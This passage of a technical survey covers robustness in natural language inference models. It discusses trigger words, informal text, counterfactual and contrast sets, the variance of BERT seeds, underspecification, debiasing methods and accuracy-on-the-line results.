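| Entailment | 90.2 | 71.2 | 25.8 |
| Neutral | 86.7 | 84.0 | 25.8 |
| Contradiction | 91.1 | 91.6 | 83.6 |

ELECTRA-small lost less accuracy than the older models, partly because the triggers were tailored to ESIM. A search against ELECTRA-small would presumably have found triggers that hurt it more. The random words lowered accuracy by about 7 points on average across the three labels, and the triggers lowered it by about 44, so the particular word matters much more than the broken grammar.

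According to Verma and Agarwal, contradictions are so resistant because their hypotheses already contain more giveaway words, and one added word that suggests another label can't outweigh them. Wallace and colleagues instead suspect that word overlap makes models favour entailment, as on HANS, and a fixed trigger can't increase the overlap.

Another possible reason is that the model is partly right. An added word usually makes a hypothesis more specific. If the premise rules out that a man is asleep, it also rules out that he is joyously asleep, so the pair is still a contradiction. But a premise that entails that a woman is outside may not entail that she is anxiously outside, so neutral becomes a sensible answer. ELECTRA-small answered neutral for 33 percent of the entailed pairs with a trigger, and some of those answers are defensible.

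The neutral pairs are better evidence of a shortcut. A premise that doesn't settle whether a hypothesis is true doesn't settle whether it is false either, so even a reader who took "nobody" as a negation should usually answer neutral. With triggers such as "cats", ELECTRA-small answered contradiction for 74 percent of the neutral pairs. In SNLI, 96 percent of hypotheses containing "cats" are contradictions.

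Further training on 6,000 pairs, half of them with triggers, restored accuracy on the attacked pairs to between 88 and 92 percent for each label. The model then did better with triggers than without them, possibly because Verma and Agarwal chose different triggers for each label. If they also did so in the training pairs, the model could have learned that "nobody" at the front indicates entailment, which would be a new artifact.

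### Slang, emoji and filler words

In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, Aluguvelly (2026) rewrote all 9,842 SNLI development pairs with fixed rules before training any model. One rule replaces formal words with slang ("friend" becomes "homie"), another replaces common nouns and verbs with emoji (about three per pair), and a third adds a filler such as "no cap", "tbh" or "deadass" to the end of the hypothesis. A final version applies all three rules. Because the study did not search for changes that would fool a model, its scores are averages rather than worst cases.

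Aluguvelly trained ELECTRA-small and the much larger RoBERTa-large on SNLI, and compared them with GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model that got instructions but no SNLI training. All of them chose between three labels:

| Model | Original | Slang | Emoji | Filler | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | 89.1 | 88.0 | 80.9 | 80.2 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.1 | 92.8 | 85.1 | 89.8 | 82.1 |
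| GPT-4o-mini | 87.9 | 87.3 | 83.0 | 86.3 | 81.6 |

ELECTRA-small beat GPT-4o-mini by about one point on the original pairs but trailed it by almost six points when all three rules applied. Filler words reduced RoBERTa-large's accuracy much less than ELECTRA-small's, but emoji reduced both models' accuracy by about the same amount.

For ELECTRA-small, the emoji result reflects the tokenizer more than the model's reasoning. The tokenizer's vocabulary of about 30,000 word pieces doesn't include these emoji, so it replaces each one with the same "unknown" marker. At least one such marker appeared in 93.6 percent of the emoji pairs. A person would also struggle to tell from "a [blank] selling donuts" whether the seller was a man. BERT-base has the same kind of tokenizer and a similarly sized vocabulary, so it would presumably have the same problem.

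Filler words are a better test of inference, because the tokenizer can represent them and they don't affect what the sentence claims. ELECTRA-small nevertheless changed its answer to contradiction on 14 percent of the entailed pairs with a filler. For example, given a premise about two young boys playing football, it labelled "boys play football deadass" a contradiction. None of the fillers occurs in SNLI's training data, so the model can't have learned to associate them with a label there, as it did with "nobody".

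Aluguvelly tried two remedies. One was to add informal versions of about half the training pairs. The other was to convert informal text back into formal text before the model reads it:

| Model and remedy | Original | Emoji | Filler | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small, informal training pairs | 89.4 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 84.5 |
| ELECTRA-small, conversion | 89.1 | 88.7 | 82.4 | 84.4 |
| ELECTRA-small, both | 89.2 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
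| RoBERTa-large, informal training pairs | 92.9 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 92.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, conversion | 93.0 | 92.7 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, both | 93.0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |

Extra training could not fully fix ELECTRA-small's emoji problem, because the model gets no information about which emoji is there. RoBERTa-large's tokenizer splits emoji into pieces instead of discarding them. RoBERTa-large recovered almost completely from training alone on SNLI, so the pieces must have contained enough information for it to learn what the emoji meant. This conflicts with Aluguvelly's argument that the pieces carry no meaning for the model and that conversion works better than training for emoji in both models.

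The training pairs, the conversion rules and the test used the same lists of emoji and fillers, so the recovery doesn't show how either model would handle new slang. However, few people replace every possible noun with an emoji, and Aluguvelly considers the losses an upper bound on those of a deployed model.

The losses also depend on how many words the rules affect. On MultiNLI, the emoji rule lowered both models' accuracy by less than a point, perhaps because the listed words, such as "man" and "running", are more common in photo captions than in government reports.

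### Revising SNLI pairs to change the label

A model that always gave the same answer would pass every test in which the label stays the same, but edits that change the label would reveal the problem.

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers edit SNLI pairs. For each pair, some workers revised the hypothesis and others revised the premise. Both groups had to write one revision for each of the two other labels, without making unnecessary changes. In one premise, an older man with glasses raises his eyebrows. The hypothesis "The man has no glasses" contradicts it, "The man wears glasses" follows from it, and "The man wears bifocals" is neutral.

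Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers settled the cases where those workers disagreed. The resulting test set has 800 pairs with revised premises and 800 with revised hypotheses. BERT, trained on about 500,000 original SNLI pairs with three labels, scored as follows:

| Test pairs | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 90.4 |
| Revised hypothesis | 74.3 |
| Revised premise | 54.3 |
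| Both kinds of revision together | 64.3 |

Annotation artifacts probably explain much of the 20-point gap between the two kinds of revision. Revising the premise leaves the hypothesis unchanged, along with any clue in it that points to the old label. But a worker who revises the hypothesis words it to fit the new label, and may well add a clue that points to that label. For instance, changing "has no glasses" to "wears glasses" removes a negation along with the contradiction.

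But a model that relied on the hypothesis alone would have done far worse than BERT's 54.3 percent. Each hypothesis appears with three premises, the original and two revisions, and each premise gives it a different label. Such a model would give the same answer all three times, so it would be right exactly once. If it got 90.4 percent of the originals right, it would get both revisions wrong in those cases and one of the two right in the other 9.6 percent, for an accuracy of 4.8 percent on the revisions. BERT's score is much closer to the 73 percent that Srikanth and Rudinger found for RoBERTa-base on their own edited premises.

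Debatable labels may explain some of BERT's errors, but they can't explain most of its loss in accuracy, because the best of the 19 models that Gupta and colleagues tested scored 82.9 percent on the revised pairs, almost 19 points above BERT. Kaushik and colleagues also found that training models on revised pairs improved the models' scores.

### Contrast sets and consistency

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed that the creators of a test set write small variations of its examples that change the correct label. They called these variations contrast sets and made them for ten existing datasets, not including SNLI. Researchers have since generated contrast sets for SNLI automatically.

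Petrov (2025), in *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding*, used a program to make 14,363 such pairs from SNLI. ELECTRA-small, trained on SNLI with three labels, scored 89.8 percent on the SNLI test set and 74.9 percent on the contrast set. The 15-point loss is hard to interpret because some of the labels look wrong. In Petrov's main example, friends hike up a rocky mountain trail, and the hypothesis "Some people are hiking on a forest trail" is labeled a contradiction. Mountains can have forests, so many readers would label the pair neutral.

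Gardner and colleagues also proposed a stricter way to score contrast sets. Consistency is the share of groups of near-identical examples in which the model labels every member correctly. Suppose a test has ten groups of five pairs, and a model gets 40 of the 50 pairs right:

| Where the ten errors fall | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| One error in every group | 80% | 0% |
| Two errors in each of five groups | 80% | 50% |
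| All ten errors in two groups | 80% | 80% |

When all groups are the same size, consistency cannot be higher than accuracy. If errors were independent, a model with accuracy *a* would have a consistency of about *a*^*k* on groups of *k* pairs. For an accuracy of 91 percent, that is 75 percent on groups of three and 62 percent on groups of five. Consistency below accuracy is therefore not evidence of a shortcut by itself. Consistency well below *a*^*k* is stronger evidence, because the model then tends to get one version of a pair wrong when it gets another right.

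A model that ignores the premise gives a hypothesis the same label whatever premise it is paired with. If a hypothesis is paired with three premises that each call for a different label, the model gets one of the three right, so its accuracy is 33 percent, the same as random guessing. But its consistency, the share of hypotheses for which it gets all three labels right, is 0 percent, while random guessing would get all three right about 4 percent of the time.

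BERT's accuracy on the original and revised SNLI pairs puts only loose limits on its consistency, meaning the share of groups in which it labels every pair correctly. For groups of one original pair and two versions with revised premises, accuracies of 90.4 percent on the originals and 54.3 percent on the revisions are compatible with any consistency from 0 to about 54 percent. If errors were independent, consistency would be about 27 percent. Calculating the actual figure requires BERT's answers to the individual pairs.

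Consistency is also more sensitive to wrong labels than accuracy is. If 5 percent of labels were wrong and the errors were spread at random, about 23 percent of groups of five would contain at least one wrong label. A model that labelled every pair correctly would fail those groups.

Gupta and colleagues applied the measure to Flan-T5-11B, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions, using Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets and a similar set about negation. The model's consistency was much lower than its score on the original examples. Asking it to write out its reasoning first didn't improve consistency on any of the datasets. Consistency was much higher than in the 2020 results on four of the datasets, but it remained low on all except the film reviews.

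### Replacing words under negation

MoNLI (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) combines single-word replacements with negation. BERT-base does well on Breaking NLI, which also replaces single words, but MoNLI tests whether a model can reverse its usual answer when the sentence contains "not".

"The child is holding a rose" entails "The child is holding a flower", because every rose is a flower. The reverse is neutral, since the flower might be a tulip. Negation swaps the directions, so "The child is not holding a flower" entails "The child is not holding a rose". The reverse is again neutral, since a child who isn't holding a rose may be holding another flower.

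Geiger and colleagues made such pairs from SNLI sentences and tested a BERT model trained on SNLI. The model did well on the pairs without negation but got nearly all of the negated pairs wrong.

A model that hadn't learned how roses relate to flowers would have to guess, and would get some of the negated pairs right by luck. BERT gets nearly all of them wrong, so it must detect which word is more general and then answer as if the "not" weren't there. This causes few errors on SNLI, because few of its premises are negated.

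## Experiments that hold the benchmark score nearly fixed

Models with nearly the same benchmark score can differ widely in robustness. One hundred copies of BERT-base, all trained on the same data, scored within 1.2 points of each other on MultiNLI, but their accuracy on sentence pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

Other researchers varied the training data or method, and in some of their experiments the SNLI score barely changed while accuracy on another test rose or fell by more than five percentage points.

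### One hundred copies of BERT-base

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned bert-base-uncased on MultiNLI 100 times, with three labels. Every run started from the same pre-trained weights and lasted three epochs. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and in the order of the training pairs. All 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the 9,815 pairs of the matched development set.

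On average, two runs also chose the same label for 93.1 percent of the pairs. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 pairs and wrong on 526. Some of those 526 have doubtful labels. One is labeled entailment although its hypothesis ends with "said the report" and its premise mentions no report. On the remaining 2,763 pairs, more than a quarter of the set, some runs were right and others wrong.

Much of the 1.2-point range could be chance. The difference between two runs' scores is the average, over all 9,815 sentence pairs, of a number that is +1 if only the first run is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. The two runs label only 6.9 percent of the pairs differently, so the variance of this number can't exceed 0.069. The standard error of the difference is therefore at most √(0.069/9,815), or about 0.27 percentage points. It would be about 0.52 if the two runs made their errors independently.

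If all 100 runs were equally accurate on an unlimited supply of similar pairs, their scores on this set would have a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points, and the best and worst scores would typically be no more than about 0.9 points apart. The actual range is a little wider, so the runs probably do differ in accuracy, but only by a few tenths of a point.

On HANS, where all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise, the runs differed far more. These are results for pairs where the correct answer is non-entailment:

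| Premise / hypothesis | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" / "The banker called the tourists" | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents saw the tourists" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
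| "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" / "The senators ran" | 14% | 70% | 41% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" / "The doctors resigned" | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author" / "The athletes saw the author" | 0% | 3% | 0% |

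Each construction has about 1,000 pairs, so the choice of pairs can't explain a range of 66 points. The wide ranges are mostly in the lexical overlap part of HANS, where the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. Average accuracy on the non-entailment pairs in that part ranged from 5 to 55 percent. Accuracy barely varied on passives, main clauses after "unless" and sentences with "or", because nearly every run got nearly all of them wrong. Accuracy on pairs where entailment is the right answer also varied little and was mostly above 93 percent.

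This helps explain why the original HANS paper and Chien and Kalita reported such different results for swapped subjects and objects. The original 0 percent is within the range of the 100 runs, but Chien and Kalita's 72.9 percent is above it. Delbari and Pilehvar's average of 32.4 percent for the whole non-entailment half is also too high, because even a run with the highest of the 100 scores on each of the three parts would average only 31 percent. Something besides the random seed, such as the number of epochs or the software, must also have affected these two results.

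### Ten copies with an SNLI score of 91 percent

McCoy and colleagues did not train on SNLI. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained BERT-base ten times on SNLI and MultiNLI together. The models scored 91.2 percent on SNLI's development set, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 points between runs. All the tests below have three labels except HANS, which has two:

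| Test | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Expected if each pair varied independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI development set | 91.2 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MultiNLI matched | 84.7 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Breaking NLI | 95.5 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| SNLI-hard | 81.3 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| SICK | 57.2 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Negation stress test | 55.4 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| HANS | 62.3 | 1.51 | 0.10 |
| Numbers stress test | 39.0 | 3.76 | 0.33 |

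The best and worst runs were about 10 points apart on the numbers test and 4 points apart on HANS. The HANS gap looks small next to McCoy and colleagues' results because it is measured over the whole set. HANS has six equal parts, so a standard deviation of 12 points on one part adds only 2 points to the standard deviation of the overall score. Zhou and colleagues' runs may have differed as much as McCoy and colleagues' did on examples with swapped subjects and objects.

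On SICK, by contrast, a new run will almost certainly score about 57 percent. That forecast is based on the model, the training data and the settings. Knowing the SNLI score doesn't improve it, because all ten runs have practically the same one. The settings also affect the SICK score. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained BERT-base on both corpora too, and their model scored 59.1 percent on SICK, about five of these standard deviations higher.

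If two models' scores on the numbers test each vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3.76 points, a published gap between single runs must exceed 10 points before it is unlikely to be chance. Averaging over five runs per model lowers that threshold to about 4.7 points.

The benchmark is also a poor guide to when to stop training. Zhou and colleagues saved each model every 500 steps, which gave 117 versions per run. They first picked the version with the best MultiNLI score, as researchers usually do. Then they picked the version that did best on 80 percent of the target test and scored it on the other 20 percent. The second method raised average accuracy from 41.1 to 48.2 percent on the numbers test, from 59.9 to 66.0 on the word overlap test, and from 61.6 to 64.3 on HANS. They don't report how those versions scored on MultiNLI, so their scores there may have been lower. The runs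 still differed, and on the word overlap test the standard deviation rose from 0.88 to 2.70.

### Why scores on rule-made tests vary so much

Zhou and colleagues trace the instability to pairs whose answers change together. Let *C_i* be 1 if a run labels pair *i* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The run's accuracy is the average of all *N* of these values, and its variance between runs has two parts:

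Var(accuracy) = (1/*N*²) Σ_i Var(*C_i*) + (2/*N*²) Σ_{i<j} Cov(*C_i*, *C_j*)

The first part measures how much the answers to individual pairs vary, and the second measures whether they vary together. A template might produce 1,000 pairs, each of which a run has a 50 percent chance of getting right. If the answers were independent, the score would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If a run always got either all of them right or all of them wrong, the standard deviation would be 50 points, and the 1,000 pairs would be no more informative than one.

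The last column of the table above is the square root of the first part. For HANS it is 0.10 points, compared with an actual standard deviation of 1.51, so nearly all of the variance comes from pairs that change together. For SNLI the actual standard deviation is slightly below the independent one because the covariances add up to a small negative number. Gains on some pairs tend to go with losses on others, which makes the SNLI score look steadier than the individual answers are.

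The most unstable sets all come from templates or rules. Zhou and colleagues found that scores varied much less on sets of natural sentences about quantities than on synthetic ones. The larger spread on HANS therefore means that each run learns a consistent response to a certain construction, which HANS repeats about a thousand times. It doesn't mean that BERT-base behaves randomly on ordinary sentences with the same grammar.

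### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The equation *x* + *y* = 10 is underspecified in the same way, because *x* = 3 and *x* = 8 are both possible. If the benchmark score is the only criterion, the choice among the equally good models is arbitrary, and they may behave very differently on other data.

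They distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the benchmark and the intended task. One of their examples of such a conflict is a model that learned to detect skin cancer partly from the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks help on the test photos, so every good run should learn to use them. When the procedure is underspecified, runs fail in different ways because the training data don't favour one solution over another.

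Both problems seem to occur in natural language inference. Learning that "nobody" suggests contradiction raises the SNLI score whenever the premise leaves some doubt about the label, so a model that ignored the word would lose a few points. Handling swapped subjects and objects properly should not lower a model's MultiNLI score, since the runs that did it better scored about the same as the rest.

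D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT-large five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MultiNLI with three labels. The 100 resulting models scored between 83.4 and 84.4 percent on the matched set. The rank correlation between this score and accuracy on HANS was 0.07, with a 95 percent interval from −0.14 to 0.27. The correlation was 0.18 for the numbers test and highest, at about 0.4, for misspelled words.

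These correlations would be low even if MultiNLI accuracy mattered for robustness. All the scores are within one point of each other, and much of that spread is probably noise from the choice of test pairs, which weakens the correlation with any other measurement. The results do show that choosing among runs by MultiNLI score is a nearly useless way to find the one that does best on HANS. They are much weaker evidence about models whose scores are far apart.

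A model's score on one of these tests was also a weak predictor of its scores on the others. Most correlations between stress tests were 0.3 or lower, and HANS correlated at only about 0.2 with the word overlap test. The pre-training seed also affected scores. On many tests, the 20 models from one pre-trained copy did systematically better or worse than those from another. McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs all shared one copy, so they probably understate how much BERT models can vary.

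### Separate basins in the loss

The differences between runs are partly visible in the weights. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) mixed pairs of the MultiNLI models of McCoy and colleagues. If two models have weights θ_A and θ_B, a mixture has the weights αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1. One can measure the loss on MultiNLI's development set as α moves from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low all the way, the two models are in the same basin, a connected region of good solutions. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them.

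Juneja and colleagues started with the five best and five worst models on the non-entailment pairs in the lexical overlap part of HANS. Mixtures of a good and a bad model had a much higher loss than mixtures of two good models or two bad ones, which kept a low loss. When the researchers grouped all the models by the loss barriers between them, they found two clusters. A model's position relative to these clusters predicted its HANS accuracy much better than the flatness of the loss around it did.

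Models in the larger cluster did better than those in the smaller one when the hypothesis rearranged the words of the premise, but they tended to accept any complete clause of the premise as true. Models in the smaller cluster did better on those clauses, though they behaved more as if word order didn't matter. A model that does well on one part of HANS may therefore do badly on another.

More training doesn't necessarily move a model out of a bad basin. Juneja and colleagues tracked models during fine-tuning on a paraphrase task. Models near the boundary between the two clusters sometimes moved into the better one, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further into it.

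The two clusters also differed in their distribution of MultiNLI scores, so even within a narrow range, the benchmark score may help tell which basin a model is in. The correlation of 0.07 that D'Amour and colleagues found suggests that it doesn't help much, although they used BERT-large.

Flatness is a more obvious candidate for a substitute, since many researchers have expected models in flat regions of the loss to be more robust. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* on several kinds of models, including BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI. Overall, flatness did not correlate well with accuracy on new data, and in several cases models in sharper regions did better on out-of-distribution tests.

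### Training on pairs like those in the test

Retraining with a new seed changes robustness only by chance. Researchers can also try to improve it directly by adding training examples of the kinds the model gets wrong. In a method called inoculation, Liu and colleagues train the model further on a small part of a challenge set to diagnose its failures.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) followed much the same plan on SNLI, with a language model writing the additional pairs. Román Jaimes first looked for two-word phrases that strongly predict the label. "Nobody is", for example, occurs in 1,784 SNLI hypotheses, all of them contradictions. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the premises of pairs with these phrases so that the same hypothesis got a different label. Two language models checked the results, and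 Román Jaimes kept only the pairs that both accepted.

The model was ELECTRA-small, with three labels. Román Jaimes trained it on SNLI and then fine-tuned it in two ways, either on 14,631 original pairs and their rewritten versions, or on the same pairs plus an equal number of random SNLI pairs, with a new sample for each epoch. Consistency here is measured on 468 groups of two, an original pair and its rewritten version:

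| Training | SNLI development set | Accuracy on contrast pairs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Then contrast pairs alone | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Then contrast pairs and SNLI pairs | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

The second method raised consistency by 17.5 points and lowered the SNLI score by one point. By Liu and colleagues' logic, the original data lacked something that ELECTRA-small was able to learn.

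The model may have lacked something other than skill at inference. The same language model wrote the training and test pairs with the same instructions, and both sets used phrases that were among the most telling. None of the rewritten pairs are neutral, so a model can improve on the test by choosing neutral less often. Doing so could also explain part of the loss on SNLI, where a third of the pairs are neutral, compared with a sixth of the contrast pairs and a quarter of the mixture.

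The rise in consistency also adds little information beyond the rise in accuracy. If errors on the two versions were independent, an accuracy of 81.6 percent would give a consistency of 66.6 percent, and 90.3 percent would give 81.5. Both measured values are within about 3 points of these figures. To show that the training helped more generally, Román Jaimes would have needed to test the model on pairs from another source, such as the revised SNLI pairs that Kaushik and colleagues collected from people.

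### Changing the weight of SNLI's own pairs

Another approach adds no new pairs but makes the model learn less from pairs whose labels are easy to guess. In a product of experts, a second model first learns to guess labels from the hypothesis alone. The main model then learns from the loss of a combined prediction, which is the product of the two models' probabilities for each label, rescaled to add up to 1.

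Suppose the main model still gives each label a probability of 1/3, and the guesser gives the correct label 0.8. The combined probability of the correct label is then 0.8, so the loss is 0.22 instead of the 1.10 it would be without the guesser, and the main model learns little from the pair. If the guesser gives the correct label only 0.1, the loss is 2.30, and the main model learns more than usual. At test time, only the main model makes predictions.

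Mathew reports a similar comparison for ELECTRA-small, trained on SNLI with three labels. Accuracy on the SNLI test set was 89.3 percent with ordinary training and 89.1 percent with the new method. With the new method, the model agreed with a model that sees only the hypothesis on 45.0 percent of pairs, down from 49.85 percent. Accuracy rose from 78.9 to 82.7 percent on 150 SNLI test pairs that contain a negation and whose two sentences share many words.

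This is weak evidence of greater robustness. The gain is about six of the 150 pairs. Agreeing with the guesser is also not necessarily an error, since the guesser is often right. A model could lower its agreement by getting more easy pairs wrong and more hard pairs right, and checking this would require separate scores for easy and hard pairs.

The method also isn't really a product of experts. Mathew divides each pair's loss by the guesser's confidence raised to the power 1.5, so pairs where the guesser is confident but wrong also get a low weight, although they are the best examples of a shortcut failing. The published weights don't match the formula. The formula gives a pair with confidence 0.38 about 3.7 times the weight of a pair with confidence 0.91, but the ratio in the paper's table is about 10.

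Stacey and Rei (2023), in *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, did the opposite and gave extra weight to pairs that the model got wrong. They used distillation, in which a small student model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger teacher. Here the teacher was an SNLI-trained BERT with 110 million parameters, which scored 90.59 percent on SNLI's test set, 80.31 on SNLI-hard and 74.97 on MultiNLI's matched set. The student was TinyBERT, with 4.4 million. These are its scores, again after training on SNLI with three labels:

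| Training of TinyBERT | SNLI test | SNLI-hard | MultiNLI matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.25 | 56.98 | 54.24 |
| The same, plus machine-written pairs with labels | 78.18 | 56.73 | 45.55 |
| Distillation | 80.34 | 60.02 | 55.82 |
| Distillation, extra weight on errors | 80.25 | 65.94 | 54.08 |
| Distillation, plus machine-written pairs without labels | 80.51 | 60.26 | 57.17 |
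| Distillation with both changes | 80.43 | 66.04 | 56.54 |

Giving extra weight to the examples TinyBERT got wrong during training raised accuracy on SNLI-hard by almost 6 points and lowered it on MultiNLI by almost 2, while the SNLI score changed by 0.09. Those examples are presumably often pairs with misleading clues, like the ones in SNLI-hard. The method reduced the weakness it targeted, but someone who judged robustness by MultiNLI would conclude that it did harm.

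### Adding text in the style of another corpus

Stacey and Rei created the machine-written pairs in the same experiment to improve accuracy on MultiNLI. They prompted GPT-3 for premises in four of the five matched genres, without showing it any MultiNLI pairs. The prompts were as simple as a request for a sentence from a popular magazine article. GPT-3 then generated hypotheses for each label, which gave 47,955 pairs in total.

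The intended labels for GPT-3's pairs were unreliable. Training TinyBERT on the pairs with these labels lowered its MultiNLI accuracy by almost 9 points but its SNLI accuracy by only 0.07 points, so anyone who monitored only SNLI would have missed the damage. TinyBERT probably learned to associate the bad labels with magazine articles and government reports, which don't resemble SNLI's captions.

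The pairs did help when Stacey and Rei dropped the labels and trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities. Accuracy rose by 1.35 points on the matched set and by 2.25 points on the mismatched set, whose genres GPT-3 had not imitated. The gain on the mismatched set makes it less likely that the student only learned the style of the new text.

The gains were smaller for BERT itself. Stacey and Rei trained one BERT to copy the average probabilities of several others, which raised its accuracy on MultiNLI's matched set from 74.97 to 75.98 percent. Adding the machine-written pairs raised it to 76.45. BERT-base scores about 8.5 points lower on MultiNLI when it is trained on SNLI instead of MultiNLI. The two steps together recovered roughly a sixth of that gap, and the machine-written pairs account for less than half of the recovery.

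### Counterfactual pairs as training data

Kaushik and colleagues had people revise pairs with small edits. Training on these revised pairs should help a model learn which words matter, and it did improve accuracy on other revised pairs.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, checked whether the benefit extended to MultiNLI. They trained RoBERTa-base on three sets: 8,300 pairs made up of 1,700 SNLI originals and their revisions, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 originals alone. They did 20 runs on each set with different seeds and settings, and repeated the ordinary SNLI condition with five different samples.

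The revised set was better than the 1,700 originals but no better than an equally large set of ordinary pairs. On most of the stress tests, the revised and ordinary sets gave similar results. On the negation test, the models trained on revised pairs did worse than both other groups, so adding 6,600 revisions to the 1,700 originals made the models less robust on that test. Huang and colleagues suspect that the revisions strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Adding "not" or "no" is often the quickest way to turn a hypothesis into a contradiction.

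Minimal edits also repeat most of the original sentence. The revised set had about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. This reduced variety may offset what a model gains from training on precise contrasts. The experiment used very small training sets, so revised pairs might still help a model already trained on all of SNLI.

### A gap in the data or a limit of the model?

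The 100 runs are good evidence that BERT-base's failures on swapped subjects and objects come partly from a gap in the training data. The best run got 66 percent of these pairs right, and every run got at least 93 percent of the entailed pairs in the lexical overlap part of HANS right, so the better runs didn't just predict "non-entailment" more often. BERT-base can apparently learn something about who did what to whom, but training on MultiNLI doesn't ensure that it does. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many equally attractive minima, and that training data with more kinds of sentences would remove some of the minima that generalize poorly.

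The results on passive sentences are harder to interpret. No run got more than 4 percent of the non-entailed examples right, but every run got at least 99 percent of the entailed ones right, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors". BERT-base seems to accept an active sentence with the same words regardless of noun order. All 100 runs make this error, so it could be a limit of the model, but it could also come from the pre-trained weights or the MultiNLI training data, which were the same in every run.

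Delbari and Pilehvar's new classifier for HANS pairs supports the explanation that the training data has a gap, but both the classifier and inoculation may succeed just by recognizing templates. A stricter test would be to train BERT-base on a few constructions where word order matters, leaving out passives, and then check whether it gets passives right.

Model size also matters, even with the same training data. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, BERT-large scored less than a point higher than BERT-base on SNLI but about 10 points higher on both HANS and the numbers test, where it averaged 72.4 and 49.6 percent. Its scores on those two tests varied between runs at least as much as BERT-base's did, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 4.2 points, so the training data still didn't determine how well a single run would do.

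## Comparisons across many models

One hundred copies of BERT-base with nearly the same MultiNLI score differed widely on HANS. Benchmark scores predict accuracy on other tests much better when the models' scores are far apart. Across about a thousand image classification models, accuracy on one test set predicts accuracy on another almost exactly. This is the strongest evidence that in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy, and part of the pattern also appears in natural language inference.

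### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 image models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out images like its training images against its accuracy on images that differed in some way. In many cases the points fell almost exactly on a line. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for:

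| Training images | New test images | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten categories) | CIFAR-10.2, collected in much the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same categories from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 photos with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet (a large photo collection) | ImageNet-V2, collected in much the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
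| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 | 162 |

The line is straight only after a change of scale:

Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) = *a* · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + *b*

The probit transform Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It turns 50 percent into 0, 84.1 percent into 1 and 97.7 percent into 2, so it stretches the scale near 100 percent, where each additional point is harder to gain.

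For CIFAR-10.1, another re-collected test set, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) estimated a slope *a* of 0.842 and an intercept *b* of −0.216. On this line, a model with 90 percent accuracy on the original test gets about 80.6 percent on the new one, a drop of 9.4 points, while a model with 99 percent gets about 95.9 percent, a drop of only 3.1 points.

A model's effective robustness is its out-of-distribution accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its in-distribution accuracy. A model can therefore be more accurate than others on new data and still have no effective robustness, if its accuracy there is only what the line predicts from its higher benchmark score.

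Most of what Miller and colleagues tried did not change effective robustness. Training on between 1 and 80 percent of the data, stopping early and changing a model's size all moved models along the same line. Pre-training on other images raised accuracy on both test sets. The pre-trained models stayed on the line in some cases and followed a different one in others.

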